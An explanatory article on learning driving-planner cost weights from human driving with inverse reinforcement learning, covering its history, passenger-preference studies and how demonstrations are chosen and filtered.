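# Tuning the cost weights of driving planners from human driving with inverse reinforcement learning

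## What cost weights do in a driving planner, and why engineers want to learn them

A self-driving car's software usually works in stages. Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby cars, people and road markings. Prediction software estimates where the cars and people will go, and the planner then chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners calculate a cost for each possible movement and choose the movement with the lowest cost. The cost weights are numbers that set how much each factor counts in this calculation, such as how much a second of delay counts relative to a little more distance from a pedestrian. Engineers traditionally set these weights by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates them from recordings of people driving.

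### How a planner chooses a trajectory

A trajectory is a sequence of positions and speeds over time. In each planning cycle, the planner generates a set of candidate trajectories that the car could physically drive from where it is now. For each candidate it computes features, which are numbers such as the smallest distance to another car or the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt). The cost function multiplies each feature by its cost weight and adds up the results. The planner passes the candidate with the lowest total to the software that steers and brakes, then starts the next cycle with fresh sensor data long before the car has finished driving that trajectory. *Automatic Tuning of Autonomous Vehicle Cost Functions Based on Human Driving Data* (Kazemi, Panikulam and colleagues, 2018), a patent application from Uber, describes a planner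 that makes a new plan several times a second, each covering perhaps five seconds. Some authors use rewards instead of costs. A reward is the same number with its sign reversed, so the planner looks for the highest total.

Planners generate candidate trajectories in different ways. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), from Volkswagen, uses a planner that works forward in short time steps. From every state it has reached so far, it samples many combinations of acceleration and wheel angle, computes the features and reward of each, and drops redundant states with low values before the next step. The finished set includes lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, although no separate module proposed them. The planner then chooses the trajectory with the highest reward that also satisfies certain fixed constraints. Uber's planner uses the weights for the same purpose,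 but it searches by repeatedly improving a trajectory until it can't reduce the cost any further.

A single cost can contain more than one adjustable number. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, the cost of being near a lane boundary is zero until the car comes within a threshold distance, then rises at a rate set by a coefficient. The cost of being near a pedestrian has the same shape. The balance between the two costs determines whether the car will cross a lane line to keep away from a pedestrian. Kazemi and colleagues call all such numbers "gains", including the thresholds, and allow for hundreds of them.

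An example with two features shows what the weights do. A car is coming up behind a slower one, and its planner has three candidates, which leave it following at a close, middle or far gap. The first feature is delay, in seconds. The second is closeness, which doubles whenever the distance to the car ahead halves.

| Candidate | Delay | Closeness | Cost if delay weight is 2 and closeness weight is 1 | Cost if delay weight is 1 and closeness weight is 2 |
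|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close gap | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Middle gap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Far gap | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4 |

With the first pair of weights the planner takes the close gap, and with the second pair it takes the middle one, although the road and the other car are the same. Only the ratio of the two weights matters here, since multiplying both by ten would multiply every cost by ten and leave their order unchanged. The close gap has the lowest cost when the closeness weight is smaller than the delay weight, the middle gap when it is between one and four times the delay weight, and the far gap when it is more than four times. So an engineer who holds the delay weight at 1 could double the closeness weight from 1.5 to 3 and see no change, then raise it from 3.9 to 4.1 and see the car switch to the far gap. A planner with more finely spaced candidates would respond more smoothly, but the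 weights would still affect its behaviour only indirectly.

### Setting the weights by hand

In hand tuning, an engineer chooses the weights by judgement and repeated tests. Kazemi and colleagues describe the process as designing the cost function, guessing plausible starting values, and then repeatedly running a simulation and a development test and adjusting the values based on the results, until the car behaves as desired. They call this process "un-scalable", mainly because each added feature interacts with the existing ones.

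Tuning is slow because it takes so much testing. Fan, Xia and colleagues, who worked on the Apollo driving system at the Chinese company Baidu, write in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that engineers need to test one set of parameters in thousands of driving scenarios or more before they can draw a conclusion about it. Engineers typically start with simple scenarios and move on to harder ones. When the current weights do badly in a new scenario, the engineers have to tune again and perhaps add parameters.

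Retuning the weights for a new scenario can also spoil the car's behavior in an old one. Suppose the car in the example follows too closely for its passengers' taste, and an engineer raises the closeness weight from 2 to 5, leaving the delay weight at 1. The car now takes the far gap, as intended. Elsewhere, the same car meets a badly parked van, which it can squeeze past (delay 0, closeness 2) or wait behind (delay 6, closeness 0.5). Under the old weights, passing cost 4 and waiting cost 7, so the car passed. Under the new weights, passing costs 10 and waiting costs 8.5, so it waits. The engineer may discover this only if the test set includes a parked van, and the obvious fix, raising the delay weight, would bring back the original complaint.

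Fan and colleagues add that features may be collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, and that this can make the tuned planner unstable. For example, a car that follows closely also tends to brake hard. If both quantities carry a cost, an engineer can raise one weight and lower the other with hardly any visible effect in the test scenarios. The old and new weights may still produce quite different behavior in a scenario where close following and hard braking don't occur together.

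Such complaints predate today's driving companies. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the trade-offs that make up driving well. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, from Carnegie Mellon University, goes further, saying that hand tuning typically yields "subpar performance that does not generalize". These researchers were all proposing a replacement for hand tuning, so they are not neutral, and a patent application has to present the older practice as deficient. Still, researchers at Uber, Baidu, Volkswagen and two universities describe much the same trouble, and the arithmetic of the parked van suggests that the method itself, rather than careless engineering, causes at least the interactions.

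### Learning the weights from driving

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward and learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL instead infers the reward from behaviour. For a driving planner, IRL starts with the trajectory a person drove and looks for weights that would have made it a good choice. Suppose a human driver in the three-gap scene settles into the middle gap. If that driver was minimising a weighted sum of delay and closeness, the closeness weight must be between one and four times the delay weight. One recorded piece of driving, or demonstration, thus gives a range of weights, and demonstrations from scenes with other delays and distances narrow it.

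A more direct way to learn from the same recordings is to copy the driver's actions. Behavioural cloning trains a model, these days a neural network, to output what the driver did when given a description of the scene. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes cloning as asking "how" an expert acts and inverse reinforcement learning as asking "why". The difference matters when the scene is new. Abbeel and Ng point out that a car can't simply follow an expert's highway trajectory, because the traffic is different each time. But a ratio between the weights on delay and closeness applies to whatever candidate trajectories the new traffic allows.

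Fan and colleagues list further difficulties with copying. It needs a lot of data with good coverage. It also suffers from covariate shift, in which a small error takes the car into a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger. Finally, some people may steer left around an obstacle and others right. A model that only minimises its average distance from both groups would aim for the middle, where the obstacle is. A cost function avoids this problem because it can give both routes a low cost.

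The best early evidence that learning rewards takes fewer examples than copying actions comes from a toy problem. Abbeel and Ng hid rewards in a few regions of a 128-by-128 grid and gave several methods demonstrations of an expert moving around it. Their IRL method approached the expert's score after only a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action wherever the demonstrations included one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The test suited the IRL method because the expert was maximising a weighted sum of features that the learner was given, and there is no guarantee that human drivers do the same.

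For a company that already has a planner, the stronger attraction of IRL may be that it leaves the planner in place. Kazemi and colleagues stress that they adjust the numbers in an existing cost function and do not teach the system to reproduce a human trajectory. Engineers can still read the weights afterwards, and fixed constraints on the car's motion still apply. But keeping the existing cost function also limits what the car can learn. If no feature measures whether the road is wet, no choice of weights will make the car leave more room in the rain.

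### From the first algorithms to the Uber filing

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. It also identifies a difficulty that remains in the field, which is that many different reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. Weights of zero, for example, make every trajectory equally good and so fit any driver. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as far as possible from the alternatives.

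Four years later, Abbeel and Ng applied inverse reinforcement learning to driving. In a simple highway simulator, one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and could use three lanes or the ground on either side of the road. The features recorded which of these the car was in and its distance to the closest car in its lane. The learned controller reproduced every style, as judged by eye. The learned weight on collisions was negative for the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, and positive for the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Their theory guarantees only performance close to the expert's, and they state that the method may not recover the expert's actual reward.

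Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, tied the learning directly to a planner. Designers of outdoor mobile robots had been turning terrain features into costs by rules of thumb, which they "painstakingly validated" by watching the robot. The 2006 method instead adjusts the weights until the demonstrated path costs less than every other path, by a margin that grows with how different the other path is. If no weights can achieve this, the method allows a shortfall but penalizes it. After training on example paths that kept to the road, the planner kept to the road in a part of the map it had not seen. It learned a quite different route from examples that seemed chosen to stay out of sight.

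A margin of that sort is hard to achieve when the demonstrator is inconsistent, as people are. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) therefore assumed that the probability of a person choosing an option falls exponentially as its cost rises, so an occasional poor choice does not distort the fit. They collected more than 100,000 miles of driving from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and learned how the drivers weighed road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for Ratliff and colleagues' method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gains are modest, and they concern the choice of streets, not movement within a lane.

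Researchers gradually began to learn weights for the car's own movement as well. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, inferred the trade-offs between costs from a few demonstrations and applied them to a robotic car in a parking lot. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, fitted weights to the recorded trajectories of individual drivers so that a car could reproduce each driver's style.

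By 2017 the idea was close to industrial use. Uber filed a full patent application on 30 May that year, following a provisional one in April. Kazemi and colleagues describe a system in which engineers select good human drives as a "gold standard" and replay the sensor logs through the planner, which plans as if it were in control. The system scores the human's plan and the planner's plan with the same cost function, then adjusts the weights so that the human's plan has the lower cost. It can also require a margin between the two costs that grows with the difference between the plans, an approach the inventors credit to Maximum Margin Planning. They also propose separate tunings for Pittsburgh and Phoenix, for sporty and cautious styles, and for cars and large trucks. The phrase "superior results" in the application is legal language and shouldn't be read as a measurement. Within the next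 two years, Baidu published work on Apollo and Volkswagen published work on its prototype, both with experiments.

### Weighted costs beside neural driving

Since then, much of the research effort has moved to end-to-end driving, in which one neural network, or several trained together, turns camera images into a planned trajectory. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, selected 641 papers published between January 2020 and August 2025. They rate conventional planners high on safety and explainability, but poor at handling situations that nobody programmed. They rate imitation learning fairly low on safety and hardly better at handling new situations. They report that, in practice, companies mostly limit learned methods to higher-level decisions, such as which manoeuvre to make, and keep conventional planning underneath as a safety layer. They also report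 that behavioural cloning is widespread in commercial operation because manufacturers can gather the data for it. These two findings conflict slightly, probably because they describe different products.

Hu and colleagues favour a combination that keeps an explicit cost function and explicit constraints and uses data to adjust both. They rate it highly in most rows of their comparison, but those ratings deserve some caution because they are arguing for the approach. IRL proper is a small part of imitation learning research, accounting for five of the 31 papers that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review in detail.

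Some neural planners still choose trajectories by cost. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) describes an end-to-end planner that samples trajectories the car can physically follow and uses a network to assign a cost to each. In the more common design, waypoint regression, the network outputs the car's future positions directly. The 2026 planner is trained to give the human's trajectory a lower cost than each sampled one, by a margin that increases sharply if the sampled trajectory hits something or leaves the road. Ratliff and colleagues used a similar method with terrain maps twenty years earlier. Because the costs now come from a network, engineers have no short list of weights to read, but they can still use a traffic-light signal or a rule monitor to raise the cost of an unsafe candidate while the car is driving, without retraining. On nuScenes, a public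 collection of recorded drives, the planner had a lower collision rate than most waypoint-regression systems. It was also competitive with them in distance from the human's path, a measure on which earlier planners with learned costs had often fallen behind.

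## Deciding whether human driving is the right model

An engineer who fits cost weights to recorded driving adopts a human driving prior, an assumption drawn from those recordings about how a car should normally drive. The fitting can't show whether the assumption is good, because it can find weights for a habitual tailgater as easily as for a driving instructor. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand whether the people in the recordings drove the way the car should.

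Treating human driving as the right model involves four assumptions that discussions of human-like driving often conflate: that drivers do what they prefer, that people want a car to drive them as they drive themselves, that what suits the driver is also legal and suits everyone else on the road, and that what is safe for a human is safe for a machine with different senses and reactions. Any of these can be false even if the others are true. For example, a commuter may prefer 80 mph on the motorway, both as a driver and as a passenger, even though that speed is illegal.

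### Drivers do not always do what they think best

Every year the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, asks drivers which risky things they have done in the past 30 days and how dangerous they think those things are. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports the answers of 2,699 licensed drivers from the summer of 2025. Of these, 91% called reading on a phone while driving very or extremely dangerous, yet 38% had read a text or email while driving in the past month. Since these figures add up to 129%, at least 29% of drivers must have done something they consider very or extremely dangerous. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other behaviour.

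| Behaviour | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Did it in the past 30 days | Smallest possible share in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a text or email on a phone | 91% | 38% | 29% |
| Driving while struggling to stay awake | 95% | 20% | 15% |
| Changing lanes quickly or following very closely | 90% | 22% | 12% |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 78% | 28% | 6% |
| Driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61% | 37% | 0% |
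| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 48% | 0% |

Speeding seems different from the other behaviours because the people who speed and the people who think it very dangerous could be two separate groups, although some overlap is likely. A recorded speed may therefore be the speed the driver wanted, whereas someone who brakes late while holding a phone almost certainly does not prefer to brake late. The survey relies on self-reports, and Zhang and Steinbach warn that drivers may under-report behaviour that others disapprove of. If so, the true overlaps are larger.

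Drivers can have several motives even for a speed they choose freely. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026) examined these motives through focus groups and a national survey. According to AAA's *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal*, drivers' top reasons for speeding were to get around slower drivers (31%), to arrive sooner (25%) and to avoid holding up traffic (21%). Their top reason for slowing down was to avoid a ticket (79%), just ahead of avoiding a crash (72%). IRL can separate these motives only if the planner has features that distinguish them. A planner is unlikely to have a feature for the chance of meeting a police car or the impatience of the driver behind. The fit would then attribute the resulting speeds to whichever features happened to vary in the same places.

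### Passengers may want a gentler car than they drive

Several methods for learning driving style, including that of Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), assume that people want a self-driving car to drive as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption on 15 students in a stationary driving simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen.

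Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route containing 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at a junction. In a later session the students sat as passengers while the simulated car carried out six of these tasks, merged into four. They experienced each task in four styles, in random order: aggressive, defensive, another student's, and a replay of their own driving. The researchers didn't tell them that any of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out some of the side-to-side wobble caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering. The students rated every style for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would like it for everyday use.

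Basu and colleagues also measured how defensive each style was. They put features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a turn on a common scale, where higher meant more defensive, and averaged them.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred style was more defensive than the student's own (p = .0121), but the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks: getting round a slow car while another approached fast in the next lane, and stopping at a light before turning left. On a simpler lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving, because several of them had left more room than the defensive car did. One student said of a replay of their own driving that they would probably have left less room.

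That student's mistake was common. On each task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style. Preferred style had a correlation of .86 with supposed own style, which had a correlation of .40 with actual own style. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

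The result is less certain than the p-value suggests. The statistical test appears to have counted each student's choice on each task as a separate observation, although the same student's choices are probably similar. Twelve of the 15 students were between 18 and 24 years old. Six students never preferred a style other than their own. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the students could pick only the best of four styles and could not show what they really wanted. The students also felt no motion, which may have dulled their sense of speed.

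Experiments in better simulators have partly confirmed the finding. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a cabin on a moving platform, in which 32 people completed drives along a winding rural road in clear weather and in rain. A passive style, with settings from the cautious end of real drivers' behaviour, scored 8.4 out of 10 for ride comfort. A replay of the participant's own driving scored 7.1 and a sporty style 5.8. The simulator controlled the speed throughout, even when participants steered, so the experiment doesn't test following distance or choice of speed.

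Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had fourteen people drive a simulated highway themselves, then ride in an automated car and adjust its settings until they found the ride comfortable. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, and kept longer gaps. Some of this difference probably comes from the software, since the car also kept closer to the middle of its lane and the participants had no setting for that.

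The most realistic test suggests instead that people want an automated car to drive much as they do. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees, none of whom worked on driver assistance, drive on a real motorway near Stuttgart. They drove the first half of the route as usual and the second half as they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their usual driving averaged 0.38 and their desired driving 0.36, which was not a significant difference. Later they rode the same route in a car that drove very defensively. Participants who drove similarly gave it an average comfort rating of 2.26, on a scale with a maximum of 3, and those who drove more aggressively gave it 1.83. This comparison is between different people,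 however, so the gap may exist because defensive drivers are easier to please.

Drivers may also be unable to demonstrate how they would like to be driven. Basu and colleagues doubted that they could, and Vasile and colleagues' data give some support for that doubt, since participants rated their normal driving as sportier when they imagined it from the passenger seat. If the same movement feels stronger to a passenger, drivers will tend to demonstrate a livelier style than they would want as passengers.

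Other evidence gives imitation only qualified support. Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, found that 24 people responded more positively to a replay of their own driving than to three automated styles, but the difference was significant only against the fastest style. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, drivers chose a comfortable speed of 99 km/h when driving manually and 96 km/h with partial automation, a difference that was not significant. The two speeds were closely correlated (.89), so a driver's manual speed was a good guide to the speed they wanted from the automation. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, read the literature as favouring imitation of the driver, but add that the benefit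 may depend on trust in the car and on conditions such as the weather.

A person's own driving therefore seems a usable first guess at how that person wants to be driven, though it is probably too aggressive. Older people may be an exception, since Vasile and colleagues cite a study in which both younger and older participants preferred a younger driver's style.

### What suits the driver may be illegal or unwelcome

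Automatic counters in British roads showed that 43% of cars broke the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024 and 44% did so on motorways, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025). Only 4% and 7%, respectively, exceeded it by more than 10 mph. These figures cover free-flowing traffic, away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, so the department expects the share for the whole road network to be lower. But drivers' choices are easiest to see in free-flowing traffic, which makes it attractive for learning weights. A planner fitted to such recordings could easily learn that driving slightly over the limit is normal.

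Figures on stopping and following are less reliable. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 53% of drivers said that others in their neighbourhood come to a complete stop at stop signs only sometimes, hardly ever or never. About 81% said that others at least sometimes pass in front of a vehicle with less than a car's length to spare. These impressions may be too harsh, since 78% of the same drivers thought they drove more safely than other people and only 1% less safely. The survey's only figure on close following itself comes from a single question, in which 22% admitted to quick lane changes or very close following.

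Regulators don't excuse a car's driving because people drive the same way. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States that had a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. According to the recall record of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the country's road safety regulator, a "rolling stop" function allowed the cars to pass through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The function worked only under certain conditions, including that the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused, but after meetings with the regulator it agreed to disable the function with a software update.

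The rolling stop was a setting that Tesla chose to offer and drivers could turn on, so it is no evidence that weights learned with IRL cause such behaviour. But if engineers fitted a planner's weights to drivers who roll through stop signs, the planner could do the same without anyone having chosen it. The regulator would presumably object just as much, and the engineers could not fix the problem by turning off a setting.

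### What is safe for a person may not be safe for a machine

Following distance shows why a human safety margin doesn't transfer directly to software. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when the one in front brakes hard. If both can brake equally well, the following car needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its brakes come on. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres in that time, while software that takes half a second covers 15 metres. A gap of 30 metres would be too short for the driver but long enough for the software.

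The advantage can also reverse. If glare or spray delays the software's recognition of the braking car to two seconds, it needs 60 metres. These delays are only illustrative, but the right gap depends on what the sensors can detect in that scene, and recordings of human drivers don't contain this information. The gap also affects the driver behind, who still reacts at human speed. An automated car that follows closely and relies on braking late and hard leaves that driver less time to respond.

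Woo and Ahn (2024) write in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* that sensor faults and limited detection caused most of the reported accidents when automated cars first appeared on public roads. Limited detection also matters for rolling stops. A person who rolls through an empty junction has looked and seen nobody, but software relies on a detector, and a full stop may give it the extra second it needs to find a cyclist it missed. Human driving habits developed around human eyesight, so an engineer who copies one should check that the reason for it still applies to the software.

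### The case for driving like a person

None of this makes human driving a bad model in general. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) argue that automated cars need to act like humans so that other drivers can predict and interpret them. They say conservative and unnatural decisions can confuse other drivers and even endanger them. Woo and Ahn suggest that such failures may help explain a rear-end collision in which a human driver hit one of Apple's test cars, and a traffic jam that Cruise robotaxis caused in San Francisco. Both teams give this argument as a reason for their research but do not test it.

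Woo and Ahn tested whether people can tell a human driver from a machine. They showed 92 people videos of a simulated car cutting in ahead of another, and asked each time whether a human was driving it. When a human was driving, 69% said so. Just 35% thought a human was driving when the car was controlled by a cautious rule-based program, which cut in only when it calculated that there was plenty of time and then held a constant speed. The figure was 74% for another program, which minimised a weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort and progress. In a smaller trial, the participants drove the other car themselves. Several said it seemed inhuman to turn the wheel suddenly at the start of the manoeuvre or to slow down while crossing the lane marking.

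The cost-minimising program's success somewhat weakens the argument for copying people, because the program could pass for human without weights learned from human lane changes. Woo and Ahn wrote its cost function themselves and used recorded driving to model how the other car would respond. Passing for human also does not prove that a car is predictable, since nobody asked the participants to predict what it would do next.

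Other drivers do seem to be uneasy around automated cars. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive and moderate drivers felt more comfortable following a human-driven car than an automated one, and aggressive drivers also felt safer behind the human-driven car. Some of that discomfort might come from knowing or suspecting that a machine is in control, even when it drives like a human.

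Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has decided that too much caution is a problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Waymo's cars had begun to drive noticeably more assertively in San Francisco. The company said it wanted them to drive confidently as well as safely, and that a busy city required this. The explanation is plausible, because an overly cautious car can block a junction or wait indefinitely for a gap. But this assertiveness is a product decision, and a company can achieve it by hand tuning as well as by learning from human driving.

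Recordings may also capture considerate behaviour that a designer would forget to include. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, point out that an ordinary cost function is selfish. As planners get better at predicting how people respond, they can exploit the fact that another driver will brake to avoid a collision. Sun and colleagues therefore add a courtesy cost, which measures how much worse off the car's plan leaves another driver than that driver would have been in some comparison case:

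courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost under the plan − other driver's cost in the comparison case)

Suppose the driver in the next lane has a cost of 3 if left alone and 5 if the automated car merges just ahead. The merge then has a courtesy cost of 2, the increase over the comparison case of being left alone. If the driver ends up better off than in the comparison case, the courtesy cost is zero, so the car gains nothing from helping. The choice of comparison case affects the outcome. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of the automated car, which was going straight on. The automated car gave way when the comparison was a world without it, or one in which it did everything it could to help, but went first when the comparison was holding its speed.

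To test whether people behave courteously in this sense, Sun and colleagues fitted weights to 100 lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California. They used maximum-entropy IRL, once with features only for speed, comfort, distance from the target lane and closeness to other cars, and once with courtesy added. They then planned 53 other lane changes with each set of weights. The weights that included courtesy produced trajectories closer to those of the human drivers and left more room for the driver behind. The improvement on these new lane changes matters because adding a feature almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting.

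Adding the courtesy feature greatly changed the other weights. With the weight on reaching the target lane fixed at 1, the weight on keeping close to the speed limit fell from about 20,800 to 196, while the weight on jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. Without this feature, an engineer might have concluded that these drivers cared a great deal about keeping close to the speed limit.

Sun and colleagues write that IRL may give a good model of human drivers, but that this "might not be what we want the car to optimize for". They suggest that a designer could make a car more courteous than human drivers, particularly when it has no passengers.

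### Whose driving, which aspects, and what to exclude

The engineer has to choose whose driving to learn from. For a privately owned car, the owner is the obvious candidate. Huang and colleagues fitted separate weights to individual drivers and predicted their trajectories better than with one set shared by all drivers. But predicting how someone drives doesn't establish how that person wants to be driven. As a compromise, *MAVERIC* (2023) proposes a system that learns the user's style and can then drive more or less aggressively than the user does. Given the passenger studies, a sensible default would be to drive slightly more cautiously than the user, with a control that lets the passenger change this.

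A robotaxi carries strangers, so its operator has no single owner whose driving it can copy. It could copy selected drivers, as Uber's engineers proposed with their "gold standard" human drives, but the result would depend on the taste of whoever selects them. It could also record many drivers and aim for a particular point in their range. Haselberger and colleagues based their passive style on the 15th percentile of real drivers' behaviour, and their average style on the mean. Defining the target this way makes the choice explicit, so other people can question it.

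Human recordings are a reasonable guide to how smoothly to change lanes or how sharply to brake for a distant light, where people's comfort is the main concern. They are a poor guide to the minimum gap, which should depend on the car's own sensors, brakes and delays. Learning only some aspects of human driving is hard, however, because a fit returns the ratios between weights, and these don't separate neatly into wanted and unwanted parts. For example, a driver in a hurry may speed, follow closely and change lanes often. If the engineer caps the planner at the speed limit and keeps the learned weights, the speeding disappears, but the high weight on delay still pushes the planner towards short gaps and frequent lane changes.

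Some behaviour should not be learned from human driving. Speed limits, red lights and stop signs are better treated as fixed constraints than as costs that a sufficiently large delay could outweigh. Recordings of drivers who are drowsy or using a phone should be filtered out where engineers can detect them. Habitually short gaps are harder to handle, because they may be fitted as a genuine preference, which would produce a low weight on closeness.

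Excluding common human behaviour also changes how other people respond to the car. If an automated car keeps strictly to a 30 mph limit, some drivers who want to go faster will overtake it, perhaps where it isn't safe. Getting around slower drivers is the reason Americans give most often for speeding. This doesn't justify letting the car speed, but the engineer should plan and test for being overtaken, because recordings of drivers who kept up with the traffic will contain few examples of it.

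## Preparing the demonstrations and the alternatives

IRL compares the trajectory a person drove with others the person could have driven instead, so the engineer has to prepare both the recorded demonstrations and the alternatives. A driver who follows a lorry at 80 km/h on a motorway is probably content with that speed if the next lane is empty, but may want to go much faster if it is full. Mistakes in the alternatives can distort the weights as badly as mistakes in the recordings, and they are easier to overlook because nobody drove the alternatives.

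### Choosing the drivers

A company with its own test cars can record its own drivers. At the self-driving company Motional, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues cut about 556 hours of skilled driving in central Las Vegas into 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each for *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). At Baidu, Fan and colleagues started from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving. The engineers know the car's braking and steering limits, and the recordings come from the sensors the planner will use. But test drivers are few and may drive unusually carefully at work.

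Ordinary traffic offers more variety. Huang and colleagues took their demonstrations from NGSIM, a public dataset that covers nearly 3,000 vehicles on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:05 in the morning. Each vehicle is in view for only 50 to 70 seconds. From each vehicle's recording, the researchers took 50 five-second pieces, then randomly picked 35 for fitting and kept 15 for testing. The pieces must overlap to fit in that time, so the test pieces share some driving with the fitting pieces, which probably makes the measured test accuracy too high.

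Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, avoided this problem. They fitted weights for single-seat electric vehicles that travel in pairs along indoor corridors, using 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people. To test the weights, they refitted them ten times, each time leaving out all of one pair's driving.

A third source is the traffic around a test car, which the car's sensors already record. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, added such vehicles to the training data of a neural planner. The planner learned by imitation rather than IRL, but the selection rules apply to both. A vehicle had to be visible throughout the scene, stay within 50 metres of the test car and be on the road, which excluded cars parked in driveways. Among the vehicles that qualified,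 the researchers favoured those whose heading changed most, since these were likely to be turning or changing lanes. They then redrew the scene from the chosen vehicle's position.

With 10,000 original scenes, adding one vehicle per scene raised the planner's score on a set of difficult simulated drives from 62.0 to 72.2 out of 100. With 100,000 scenes, the gain was smaller, from 74.8 to 77.4. The benefit of favouring vehicles that turned is less clear. Choosing at random among the eligible vehicles instead lowered the score from 58.6 to 49.6 with 1,000 scenes, but raised it slightly with 10,000.

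That rule has a further problem for IRL because it selects drivers by what they did. If most demonstrations come from people who changed lanes, the fitted weights will make lane changes look more attractive than they are to drivers in general. Sonmez and colleagues also warn that some of the surrounding drivers may be unsafe, and leave filtering them out to future work. A company can't choose these drivers, and it doesn't know where they are going or what they can see.

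### Removing uninformative and unsafe stretches

Much recorded driving carries little information about the weights. On an empty, straight road, almost any sensible weights would make the planner hold its lane and speed. Fan and colleagues therefore removed frames with no obstacles or speed changes, which still left 718 million frames.

Filtering demonstrations can bias the weights in the same way as choosing drivers by what they did. To learn how to follow other cars, Phan-Minh and colleagues removed scenes in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. This was reasonable because their planner generated only trajectories along a given route. If the alternatives had included lane changes while the demonstrations did not, the weights would have been fitted to drivers who never change lanes, however slow the car in front. An engineer can avoid this by filtering on what the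 scene looked like before the driver acted, or by removing a manoeuvre from the demonstrations and the alternatives together.

Some situations are rare in recordings but common for the planner. Morales and Ferreri's drivers were almost always at cruising speed, but their planner has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. Morales and Ferreri therefore drew a quarter of their 900 sampled moments from driving below 0.6 metres per second. They note that without such moments, the fitted weights would not penalize standing still. In the Motional data, the car went straight in about 90% of scenes and followed another vehicle closely in only 6%.

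An engineer can delete an unsafe stretch of driving or replace the driver's trajectory with a safer one. Phan-Minh and colleagues replaced trajectories by first removing possibly unsafe candidates and then treating the remaining candidate closest to the driver's trajectory as the driver's choice. Their planner collided more often in simulation when they skipped this step. But replacement doesn't remove every bad habit. A tailgater's trajectory becomes one with the smallest gap the filter allows, so the weight on closeness still comes out low. If the engineer regards the whole episode as bad driving, deleting it is safer.

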